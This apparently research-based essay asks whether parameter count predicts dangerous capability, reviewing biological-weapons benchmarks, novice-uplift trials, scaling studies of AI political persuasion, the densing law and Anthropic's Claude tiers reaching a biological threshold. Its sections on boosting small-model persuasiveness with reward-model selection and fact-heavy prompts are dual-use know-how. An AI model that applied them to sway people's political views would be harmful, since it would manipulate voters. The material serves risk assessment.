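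Whether a model beats the experts also depends on the test. On WMDP-Bio, every model in the table scores well above them. On BioLP-Bench, where the model has to find the error itself instead of choosing from a list, even the 405B model reaches less than a third of the expert score, and no open-weight model that Shanghai AI Lab tested scored above 22%. A developer could cite BioLP-Bench to support publishing all three sizes, or WMDP to support withholding them.

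Reasoning before answering can also outweigh a size tier. Alibaba's Qwen 3 models can work through a problem step by step or answer immediately. When asked to predict whether a protein is toxic, the 8B model was right 47.1% of the time without reasoning and 84.7% with it. The 32B model without reasoning scored 80.4%, and Llama 3.1 405B scored 79.4%. Reasoning changed the 8B model's WMDP-Bio score by less than two points, presumably because recalling a fact requires little reasoning. The research organization Concordia AI tracks models from 15 developers, and its *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* likewise reports far higher capability scores for reasoning models, but little variation between models on WMDP-Chem.

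More recent tests are harder to pass by guessing. SecureBio calls the Virology Capabilities Test its flagship measure of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that textbooks often omit. Each question lists four to ten statements about a laboratory problem, and the model must select exactly the correct ones. Random guessing would succeed about once in 16 tries with four statements and about once in 1,000 with ten. In November 2026, Reflection AI published scores for the 107 questions that need no images. Experts had scored 21.1%. GLM-5.2 led with 56.4%, and Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro tied for third with 52%.

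On a related test about human pathogens of concern, all 13 models, including the 30B Muse Glimmer, scored between 48.3% and 61%, above the expert reference of 31%. The top five were within one point of each other, a difference too small to be meaningful on a 100-question test. They included DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from the company's lighter product line, but not V4 Pro, which is an older version. Because the models come from many developers and generations, these results can't be used to test whether dangerous capability rises with parameter count within a family. They do show that a 30B model can now score well above an expert baseline on questions chosen for their relevance to biological weapons.

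Beam scored highest on the pathogen test, at about twice the expert reference, and Reflection published the model's weights anyway. The company reasoned that Beam added no material risk beyond that of comparable open models already available. OpenAI reasoned similarly before releasing the last GPT-2 model, and the same objection applies.

### From exam questions to the laboratory bench

How much these scores matter depends on whether a model that answers such questions can also help a person do the work. *The WMDP Benchmark* says that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but that a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. WMDP is therefore more useful for ruling out danger than for establishing it. By the expert baseline, though, it would rule out danger only for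 the very smallest models in these two families.

The most direct evidence comes from a randomized trial in a real laboratory, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Half could use the internet but not language models. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The researchers had picked these models for their scores on tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test.

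The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. People with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Assembling DNA went less well, partly because the models often produced incorrect sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

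The trial leaves open the possibility that the models helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterward, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A large effect on novices is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is still plausible. The models of late 2026 are also much stronger, and people with more training might have benefited more from the ones in the trial.

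Results were quite different for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and that they beat experts on three of the four tests with an expert comparison. The models often did even better on their own, so the novices were not getting everything they could from them. Novices may likewise miss some of the advantage that a larger model has on a knowledge test.

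A small experiment in Reflection's report points in that direction. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, ten using Beam and ten using the Chinese model Kimi K3. Both models had scored above 50% on the virology test, more than twice the expert score. Yet 17 of the 20 plans scored zero, and one participant earned about 85% of the Kimi group's points. That plan is a reason for caution, because an average can hide the rare person who gets real help, and a sample of 20 is far too small to estimate how rare such people are.

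Neither experiment compared sizes within a family. The plausible range reaches 2.62, so the results do not clearly show that the best models of mid-2025 failed to help novices. If they had, the ordering claim would imply that smaller models in the same families would fail too. A developer deciding about an 8B or 70B model has only knowledge tests to go on, and these rank the sizes fairly well but do not establish the score at which a model becomes dangerous.

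## Political persuasion: model size against post-training

Researchers can measure persuasion more directly than weapons knowledge. They don't need a proxy such as an exam score, because they can have a model argue for a policy and then ask people whether they support it. (The GPT-2 surveys stopped short of this, since they asked only whether readers found a story credible.)

Early evidence suggested that small models were less persuasive. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that Anthropic's compact Claude Instant 1.2 changed opinions significantly less than Claude 3, whose arguments were nearly as effective as human ones. But those models differed in generation and training as well as size. Two large experiments led by Kobi Hackenburg of the University of Oxford tried to isolate the effect of size.

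### One message from each of 24 models

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 24 models on 25,982 American adults in April and May 2024 (*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, 2025). Twenty-two were open-weight models from five families, with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The others were GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, whose sizes are secret. They assumed 300 billion parameters for each of these two and found that larger assumptions gave similar results. To stop differences in post-training from distorting the comparison, they fine-tuned the raw pretrained version of each open model on the same 10,000 examples.

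Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten issues, such as abolishing the electoral college. A participant read one message and then rated the policy on a scale from 0 to 100, while a control group gave ratings without reading anything. The difference between the groups is the persuasive effect, in percentage points. A model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points, and the effect rose with the number of parameters *N*:

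$$\text{effect} = a + 1.26\,\ln N$$

Here *a* is a constant. Each doubling of size adds 1.26 × ln 2, or about 0.9 points, and each tenfold increase adds about 2.9. Going from 1 to 2 billion parameters therefore adds as much as going from 150 to 300 billion. The pattern held when the researchers accounted for differences between families, so it supports the ordering claim.

On this curve alone, the largest size would still matter, since 2.9 points is half the average effect. The case for a ceiling depends on a second analysis, in which the researchers tried other curves and found that a log-logistic one, which levels off, fitted best. It implies that a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than 1 point more persuasive than one with 300 billion, and a model with 30 trillion only 1.25 points more. A power law would put the gain at perhaps 5 points. The researchers had not planned this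 analysis, and several curves fitted almost equally well, so the ceiling is less certain than the upward slope.

Hackenburg and colleagues also stress that the two commercial models were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. The study's preprint, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), reports that the 14 smallest models shared a quarter of the participants who read AI messages, while the two commercial models shared another quarter. That is roughly 350 readers for each small model and 2,400 for each commercial one. With 350 readers, a real gap of two or three points could easily go undetected.

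Larger models may be more persuasive mainly because small ones sometimes fail to produce a usable argument. Returns to size would then diminish because a model that always succeeds can't improve on this. Hackenburg and colleagues scored each message on whether it was in readable English, on topic and on the right side of the argument. Models that averaged two or less out of three were not persuasive at all, and the two commercial models had perfect scores. After adjusting for this score, the researchers no longer found a significant effect of size. Message length, readability, and moral or emotional language did not predict persuasiveness either. However, the score could reflect some other ability that the researchers didn't measure.

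### Separating scale from post-training in conversation

The second experiment used conversations, which were more persuasive. A written message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved opinion by 2.9 points more. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (*Science*, 2025). The three studies had 76,977 participants in the United Kingdom, but only 42,357 different people, because some took part more than once. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

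Scale in this experiment means training compute, so the models rank slightly differently than they would by parameter count. Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, ranks above Qwen1.5-14B, trained on 4 trillion. The models range from Qwen1.5-0.5B to xAI's Grok 3, which used about 64,000 times as much compute by outside estimates.

Hackenburg and colleagues separated the effects of scale and post-training by holding each constant in turn. They gave the open models identical post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations unrelated to persuasion. Among these models, a tenfold increase in compute increased persuasion by 1.83 points. When they included models with their developers' own post-training, the increase was 1.59 points, with a plausible range of 1.07 to 2.13. Among the developer-trained models alone, scale had no reliable effect.

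The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the two are thought to have the same scale but different post-training. The newer version also beat GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which had about 5 and 12 times its estimated compute. Outsiders can't confirm exactly what OpenAI changed between the versions, so this comparison is less controlled than the one among open models.

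### How many tenfold increases one training step is worth

The researchers also trained the 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 to persuade. One method fine-tuned the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This added 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant.

The other method used a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, Llama drafted 12 replies and the reward model picked the one it rated most persuasive. This added 2.32 points on average.

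Prompts mattered about as much. The researchers randomly assigned one of eight prompts to each conversation. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from psychology, such as appealing to a person's moral values, did worse than that basic instruction.

Dividing a gain by 1.59 converts it into tenfold increases in compute. For the newer GPT-4o, the calculation is

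$$\frac{3.50}{1.59} \approx 2.2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 10^{2.2} \approx 160$$

By this estimate, OpenAI would have needed about 160 times the training compute to get the same improvement from scale alone.

| Change | Gain in points | Tenfold increases | Compute multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.50 | 2.2 | 160 |
| Reward model, Llama 3.1 | 2.32 | 1.5 | 29 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 1.4 | 28 |
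| Personal information about the participant | 0.43 | 0.3 | 2 |

The multiples are very sensitive to the slope. Across the slope's plausible range, the GPT-4o step is equivalent to increasing compute by a factor of 44 to about 1,900. Even 44 is close to the roughly 51-fold gap between the smallest and largest Llama 3.1 models in the experiment.

### Whether the 8B model matched GPT-4o

Hackenburg and colleagues report that using a reward model raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg said that fine-tuning can make even tiny, easily obtained models as persuasive as huge commercial ones.

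That description is partly misleading. Fine-tuning Llama itself had almost no effect on persuasion. The improvement came from using a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, a much larger proprietary model, as the reward model to choose among the 8B model's replies. Someone who wanted to run the whole system on downloaded models would have to train a replacement reward model, and the experiment did not test whether a small one would work. They would also need thousands of conversations with measured changes in opinion, although a well-funded campaign could pay for those.

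GPT-4o's score also changed between versions, reaching 11.8 points in the March 2025 version. The reward model helped the proprietary models less, adding only 0.6 points on average. The researchers suspect that these models' draft replies were too similar for choosing among them to matter much. If so, this kind of selection narrows the gap between model sizes.

The 9-point effect matters most to a developer deciding whether to publish an 8B model, because others could get it from the same parameters through post-training. A test of the model as released would have found an effect of about 6 points, well short of GPT-4o's. Task-specific training raises a similar problem for small models in cybersecurity.

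Much of the effect of prompting and post-training seems to come from how many checkable factual claims the model makes. Each additional claim was associated with an increase in persuasion of about 0.3 points. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. Models that aren't the largest in their family can also follow that instruction.

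The claims did not have to be true to persuade. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. But Llama 405B was no more persuasive when told to make things up. Among the open models with identical post-training, larger ones were reliably more accurate, so a small model used for propaganda may persuade nearly as well as a large one while spreading more falsehoods.

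### AI against expert persuaders

A hazard threshold could naturally be set at the point where a model out-persuades skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026) found that frontier models had passed that point. The models moved opinion 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. After further coaching, including practice against the AI, the debaters still trailed by 4.1 points.

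The study compares six frontier models with people and includes no small models, so it can't show where in a family the threshold lies. Its results do suggest that the AI's advantage came partly from writing long replies quickly. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When limited to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters. Small models can also write long replies quickly, so they may share much of this advantage.

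A rough comparison with the earlier experiment suggests the same thing. The debaters' effect was 8.3 points before coaching and 9.7 after it, while Llama 3.1 8B with the reward model had an effect of about 9 points in the earlier experiment. Because the two experiments used different issues and control groups, the comparison is a reason to test small models against experts, but it isn't evidence that the models would win.

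### Surveys, donations and fading effects

Changing someone's survey answer is easier than changing their behavior, so the 2026 study had Claude Opus 4.6 compete with professional fundraisers to persuade participants to donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7. The money was real, but the stakes were tiny, and the study included only one large model. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier work in which effects on attitudes and on behavior were sometimes uncorrelated. The relationship between model size and persuasion might therefore differ between survey answers and votes or donations.

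The effects also fade. In the 2025 conversation experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, while the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months. An effect that lasts a month could still matter just before an election, and none of these experiments tested whether repeated conversations would sustain it.

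The hardest objection to answer seems to be that participants were paid. In the 2025 experiment, they could leave after two turns without losing their fee, and they stayed for seven on average. This suggests some real interest, but they had already agreed to take part in a study. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that few people may choose to have long, fact-heavy political arguments with a chatbot in ordinary life. Political opponents can also attack the chatbot's credibility. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that a short warning that ChatGPT was biased against a participant's party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%.

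These objections are good reasons to doubt that any of the models could swing an election, but they apply to small and large models alike. If the main obstacle is getting people to talk to the chatbot, a cheap model that can hold many conversations may be more useful to a propagandist than one that is a point or two more persuasive.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

At least one major developer still sets a threshold in this area. Google DeepMind (2025) added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* that September. The level covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts," as quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Version 3.1 of the framework, published on April 17, 2026, still lists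 it.

The definition does not include a model size or a number of percentage points. Google DeepMind (2026) described the level as exploratory in March 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, criticizes the framework for relying on the company's own judgment with little external accountability.

Google DeepMind's test resembles the Hackenburg experiments. It measures participants' attitudes, randomly assigns each participant to a model explicitly instructed to steer them, a model without such instructions, or no AI, and then measures their attitudes again along with their behavior. Testers could run this on a small model as easily as on a large one. If the model's weights will be public, they would also need to test it with the best available prompt and a reward model, since those raised Llama 3.1 8B's persuasiveness more than a tenfold increase in training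 compute would have.

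## How many parameters a given capability needs over time

Post-training made an 8B model more persuasive without adding parameters. Developers keep finding improvements like this, so a capability that needed 70 billion parameters one year may need far fewer the next. If so, the stability claim is false, and any size limit a developer sets will go out of date, at a rate that depends on the capability.

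### The densing law

*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) aims to measure how much ability a model has per parameter by comparing it with a reference model. If the reference model would need 12 billion parameters to match a model with 4 billion, the smaller model has a capability density of 3.

To find out how many parameters the reference model would need, the researchers first trained six very small models, from 5 million to 800 million parameters, on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. They measured each model's loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions and fitted a curve much like the Chinchilla formula:

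$$L = aN^{-\alpha} + bD^{-\beta}$$

Models this small mostly guess on benchmarks, so their scores are no use for predicting how a larger model would do. The researchers therefore took larger, well-trained models and fitted a second curve, which converts loss *L* into a benchmark score *S*:

$$S = \frac{c}{1+e^{-\gamma(L-l)}} + d$$

This curve is S-shaped. It is flat at the bottom, where models are guessing, and at the top, where they are near the maximum score.

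The last step runs both curves backwards. The researchers take a model's actual score, find the matching loss, and then find how many parameters the reference model would need to reach that loss after training on 1 trillion tokens. They call this number the effective parameter size, and divide it by the model's real size:

$$\text{density} = \frac{\text{effective parameter size}}{\text{actual parameter size}}$$

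Xiao and colleagues calculated the density of 29 open models on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. Meta's first LLaMA models, from February 2023, had densities below 0.1. Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B, both from 2024, reached about 3. The researchers then fitted a line to the highest density achieved by each date:

$$\ln(\text{maximum density}) = At + B, \qquad A \approx 0.0073 \text{ per day}$$

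The doubling time is ln 2 / 0.0073, or about 95 days. The preprint's summary gives a slightly longer 3.3 months. The later journal version covers 51 models released up to April 2025 and puts the doubling time at 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law", revealing inherent trends in efficient development*. Doubling every 3.5 months is about an 11-fold increase per year.

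MiniCPM-1-2.4B matched Mistral-7B 127 days after Mistral's release, with about 34% of the parameters. The preprint's formula predicts 40% for that interval. This example illustrates the formula but doesn't independently test it, because the data used to fit the formula include models from both series.

### How long until a 7B model matches today's 70B

A 7B model has to become ten times as dense to match a 70B model. Ten is about 3.32 doublings, so the wait is

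$$t = T\,\log_2\frac{70}{7} \approx 3.32\,T$$

where *T* is the doubling time. The table also gives the wait for an 8B model to match a 405B one, the range of sizes in Llama 3.1.

| Doubling time | 7B matches today's 70B | 8B matches today's 405B |
|---|---|---|
| 95 days (preprint) | 10 months | 18 months |
| 3.5 months (journal version) | 12 months | 20 months |
| 7 months (twice as long) | 23 months | 40 months |

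The time a smaller model takes to match a larger one is proportional to the doubling time. But even in the slowest case, a developer who found a 70B model to be just over a hazard threshold could treat 7B as a safe size for less than two years.

These figures assume that the 70B model is as dense as any model of its time, because the law describes only the record-holders. Large models often aren't that dense. Llama 3.1 405B was among the best open models of 2024 but not among the densest, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to limited computing power and data for training a model that large. If today's 70B model has only half the record density, the record would have to rise fivefold before a 7B model could match it, which takes about 8 months at the journal version's rate. An average 7B model would take longer, but the record-holder matters more for safety because an attacker can choose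 which model to download.

### Home computers, a fixed score and the price of an answer

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports in *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) that it takes a year or less before people can run a model as good as a leading one on their own computers. The underlying analysis, archived on Longterm Wiki, gives a lag of 6 to 12 months for models of up to 40B parameters on an RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card that cost under $2,500. Epoch AI concludes that any capability that appears in the leading models will probably be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

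This lag can't be converted into a doubling time, because the sizes of the leading models are mostly secret. Better graphics cards also explain little of it. Xiao and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power a given sum can buy doubles every 2.1 years. Adding this to the growth in density shortens the doubling time only to 88 days.

The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University, has tracked the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU. Scientific American, citing the 2025 edition, reports that this model had 540 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion in 2024, a 142-fold drop. Assuming a two-year interval, the required size halved every 3.4 months, which closely matches the densing law. But the 2022 figure is too high, because Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, scored 67.6% on MMLU that year. Starting from Chinchilla, the drop is 18-fold and the halving time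 is 5.7 months. At that rate, a 7B model would match a 70B one after about 19 months.

The newest edition, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), compares Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, with xAI's Grok 4, which it lists at 3 trillion parameters. It calls their results comparable on several benchmarks, including a 2025 mathematics competition. That is generous, at least for the mathematics, because the accompanying chart gives Olmo 3 a score of 78.1% and Grok 4 92.7%, which means Olmo got three times as many answers wrong. Olmo's score is still impressive for a model about one ninetieth the size of Grok 4.

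Prices have fallen at a similar rate. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games has dropped by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. A score of 75% cost about 30 cents per question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored about the same for $0.0004 per question, a roughly 725-fold decline (Tabarrok, 2026, *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*).

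The decline is fastest when a capability is new. 爱范儿's *AI智力进入大降价时代* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Epoch AI report, gives a rate of about 75-fold a year for new world-best scores, slowing after about two years. It also repeats Epoch AI's warning that three years of data are too few to establish every trend.

Price is only a loose guide to size. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a slower decline in price, of 5- to 10-fold a year, and attributes it to economic forces, better hardware and better algorithms. Xiao and colleagues found that the price of GPT-3.5-level performance had halved every 2.6 months, faster than density was doubling, partly because companies had improved the software that runs the models. Still, price itself matters to an attacker, because a task that a model completes only once in several hundred attempts is expensive at 30 cents per attempt and almost free at a fraction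 of a cent.

### Why small models keep improving

Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the gain in density to more and better training data. Meta, for example, trained Llama 3 on more than ten times as many tokens as the first LLaMA generation. Since the reference model is always trained on 1 trillion tokens, a developer can raise a model's density just by training it for longer.

Some of the apparent efficiency is therefore paid for in training compute. Epoch AI estimates that reaching the same capability takes about six times less training compute each year. If the parameters needed fall 11-fold and the compute only 6-fold, the relation *C* ≈ 6*ND* implies that the number of training tokens has to rise:

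$$\frac{11}{6} \approx 1.8$$

The smaller model would train on nearly twice as much text in total, and about 20 times as much per parameter. This comparison is very rough because the two estimates come from different models and benchmarks. It suggests that a limit based on training compute would also go out of date, but more slowly than one based on parameter count.

Better data can substitute for more data. The Olmo team removed duplicate text on a large scale, selected documents for quality and changed the data mixture between training stages. Stanford HAI credits this work for Olmo's results, which took far fewer tokens than other leading models used.

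The evidence on distillation is less clear. Xiao and colleagues compared five small models with the larger ones from which developers had distilled or pruned them. Only Gemma-2-9B was denser than its parent. The researchers suspect that developers had not trained the others for long enough. However, this comparison is weak evidence on whether distillation makes a small model more dangerous. A better test would compare the small model with one of the same size trained without a larger model's help. The distilled model could easily outperform that one while remaining less dense than its parent.

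Xiao and colleagues tested only base models, before any fine-tuning for conversation or reasoning, and used basic prompts. Their published doubling time therefore excludes gains from post-training, such as Qwen 3 8B's large improvement in predicting protein toxicity when it used reasoning. With post-training included, the size needed for some tasks has probably fallen faster than the law implies.

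On MMLU, density grew about 50% faster after the release of ChatGPT, with the doubling time falling from about 144 days to 95. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to higher investment and to the spread of good small open models, which let more researchers join in. If investment fell, the trend would presumably slow down.

### Contaminated benchmarks

A model may score well because its training text contained the test questions. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that many developers now mix exercises resembling benchmark questions into the main training run. Benchmarks also contain invalid questions. Stanford HAI cites a review that found them in nine widely used tests, from 2% of one MMLU mathematics set to 42% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

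Capability density is unusually sensitive to small errors in scores because, near the top of the S-shaped curve, a slightly higher score corresponds to a much larger reference model. For example, Llama 3.1 70B and 405B scored only two points apart on WMDP-Bio. If leaked questions had added two points to the 70B model's score, it would have matched a model almost six times its size.

Contamination makes the measured trend look faster only if newer models have more of it, which seems likely given how training has changed. But it can't easily explain the whole trend, because Epoch AI also found a lag of a year or less on LMArena, a website where people submit their own questions and vote on the answers. Developers can't train on those questions in advance, although they can tune models to please the voters.

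### Rare facts do not compress

There is a firmer objection for hazards that depend on specialist knowledge. A better training method can teach a small model to reason, but the year in which an obscure university opened can't be worked out by reasoning. The model has to store it. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, cites estimates that models can store about 2 to 3.6 bits of knowledge per parameter. At 2 bits, a 7B model could hold

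$$2 \times (7 \times 10^{9}) = 1.4 \times 10^{10} \text{ bits} \approx 1.75 \text{ gigabytes}$$

and a 70B model ten times as much. Li also cites an estimate that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters.

To test whether this limit has moved, Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. The hardest cover facts such as the founding years of little-known institutions and the research fields of little-cited computer scientists. Across 100 open models with known release dates, accuracy depended strongly on size and hardly at all on release date. If the densing law applied to these questions, accuracy at a given size should have risen by 1.29 percentage points per month. It rose by 0.13, with a plausible range from −0.04 to 0.33.

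Even at the top of that range, progress would be about a quarter as fast as the law predicts. 7B models would take almost four years, instead of one, to match today's 70B models on rare facts. At the central estimate they would take nine or ten years, and the data are also consistent with their never catching up.

Li's paper has serious flaws. Two critics who sign as Benjamin and Lawrence reran an earlier version and found that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and that the code did not score models the way the paper described. Fixing both problems cut Li's estimate of GPT-5.5's size from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. But the finding that recall does not improve over time held in every check they ran, including comparisons within a single developer's models and within a single family. They disagree with Li's claim to have falsified the densing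 law, which was never meant to cover this kind of recall. They also call the densing law paper "very suspect" but don't explain why.

Li found that total parameters predict factual recall better than active parameters do in mixture-of-experts models. This supports the guess that dangerous capabilities that depend on obscure facts track total parameter count.

The protection this gives depends on how obscure the dangerous facts are. Many of the facts that WMDP tests are apparently common enough for tiny models to learn, since even Qwen 2.5 1.5B beat the expert baseline in biology. The limit also applies to the total a model stores, not to each subject separately. English text contains very roughly one bit of information per character, so a thousand textbooks of a million characters each come to about a billion bits, or 7% of what a 7B model could hold. Someone who only needed virology could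 fine-tune a small model on it and accept the loss of unrelated facts, such as the founding years of universities.

### Search tools and long tasks

An attacker can also avoid the storage problem by giving the model a search tool. Stanford HAI describes retrieval-augmented generation as fetching documents when the user asks a question and adding them to what the model reads, so the model can use facts that its parameters don't contain. Li cites earlier work in which retrieval succeeded on unpopular facts that the model failed to recall from memory.

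A small model with search still has to know what to look for, recognize it, and combine it with everything else. According to research that Stanford HAI cites, models are good at simple lookups in long documents but struggle to collect several matching pieces or to apply conditions across the whole text. These are skills rather than facts, and small models have been gaining skills quickly, so a small model with search is held back mostly by the abilities that are improving fastest. A developer who tests a small model without tools may be measuring a limit that users can quickly remove by adding them.

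Much laboratory know-how has never been written down, so a smaller model can't find it by searching. A larger model couldn't have learned it from text either, so this limit gives little reason to treat the two differently.

Long tasks may be a better reason to think that small models are further behind than their scores suggest. The five benchmarks in the densing law ask for one answer at a time. In a project with many steps, mistakes add up. Suppose a large model gets each step right 99% of the time and a small one 95%, and any mistake ruins the result. On a single step they are only four points apart. Over 50 steps, the chances of success are

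$$0.99^{50} \approx 61\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.95^{50} \approx 8\%$$

Real projects leave more room for error than this, because the model and the person using it can both check the work and try again. We can't tell from the densing law whether small models are catching up on long tasks as fast as they are on exam questions.

### Trends on dangerous-capability tests

None of these trend studies used a dangerous-capability test. Xiao and colleagues measured general knowledge, logic, mathematics and code, Li measured obscure facts, and Roodman measured mathematics, science and games. GPQA Diamond, which Epoch AI used in its work on both prices and home computers, comes closest because it includes graduate-level biology and chemistry. But it tests general science, and a model can do well on it without being able to help with a weapon. The 3.5-month doubling time therefore should not be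 applied directly to a biological or cyber threshold.

WMDP would be suitable for such a study, since anyone can run it on any open-weight model, old or new. The FAR.AI scores can't show a trend over time, because all eleven models came out in the second half of 2024. They do show that size was an unreliable guide even then. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 67% in biology and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B scored 66%, while Qwen 2.5 32B scored 81% and Llama 3.3 70B scored 82%. In both pairs, the Qwen model got nearly the same score with about half as many parameters. At the journal version's rate, the number of parameters needed for a given capability halves every three and a half months.

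Developers' risk classifications also suggest that hazardous capabilities appear in smaller tiers over time. Claude Haiku 5.5, from Anthropic's smallest tier, has reached a biological threshold that Opus 4 reached first. Without parameter counts, however, nobody outside the company can calculate how quickly the number of parameters needed is falling.

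## Claude: one biological threshold reached by Opus, then Sonnet, then Haiku

Anthropic has measured its Claude models against the same biological threshold since May 2025, and all three main tiers have reached it. The threshold is significant help to someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, in making a known biological weapon. Opus reached it first, Sonnet about four months later, and Haiku, the smallest tier, about a year after Sonnet. Anthropic doesn't publish the weights of any of these models, so it could add safeguards as each tier reached the threshold. If an open-weight developer had the same results and published its smallest tier, it would have released a model at the threshold in 2026 and been unable to recall it.

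### From ASL-3 to CB-1

The threshold has had two names. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to test models for catastrophic risks before release. Until early 2026, the tests determined each model's AI Safety Level (ASL), a package of safety and security measures. ASL-2 applied to less dangerous models, and ASL-3 was stricter. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Haiku 4.5, the dividing line in biology was whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to create, obtain and deploy biological weapons.

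In February 2026 Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of the policy. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of part of a later system card, the new version relies less on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall risk assessments. Anthropic now calls the relevant capability level CB-1. Its definition in *CB Threat Models*, on the same site, is nearly the same as the old wording but adds chemical weapons.

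ASL-3 is a set of protections and CB-1 is a level of capability, but Anthropic's statements connect them. In the model summaries on its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) writes that it deployed Opus 5 "with ASL-3 protections, treating it as having CB-1 capabilities". It treats Sonnet 5 the same way as Sonnet 4.6, which it had released under ASL-3. ASL-3 doesn't appear in the summary for Haiku 5.5, but the model has the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5. A model under ASL-3 in 2025 and a model that Anthropic treats as CB-1 in 2026 have therefore reached the same threshold, provided the company's judgment has stayed consistent.

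| Generation | Haiku | Sonnet | Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | no model | below (May 2025) | at threshold (May 2025) |
| 4.5 | below (October 2025) | at threshold (September 2025) | at threshold (November 2025) |
| 5 | no model | at threshold (June 2026) | at threshold (July 2026) |
| 5.5 | at threshold (October 2026) | at threshold (September 2026) | at threshold (September 2026) |

Anthropic also released Opus 4.1 under ASL-3. In 2026 it added Mythos, a more capable class above Opus, and Fable, the same model with extra safeguards for general use. It treats those models as CB-1 too.

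### What "at threshold" means

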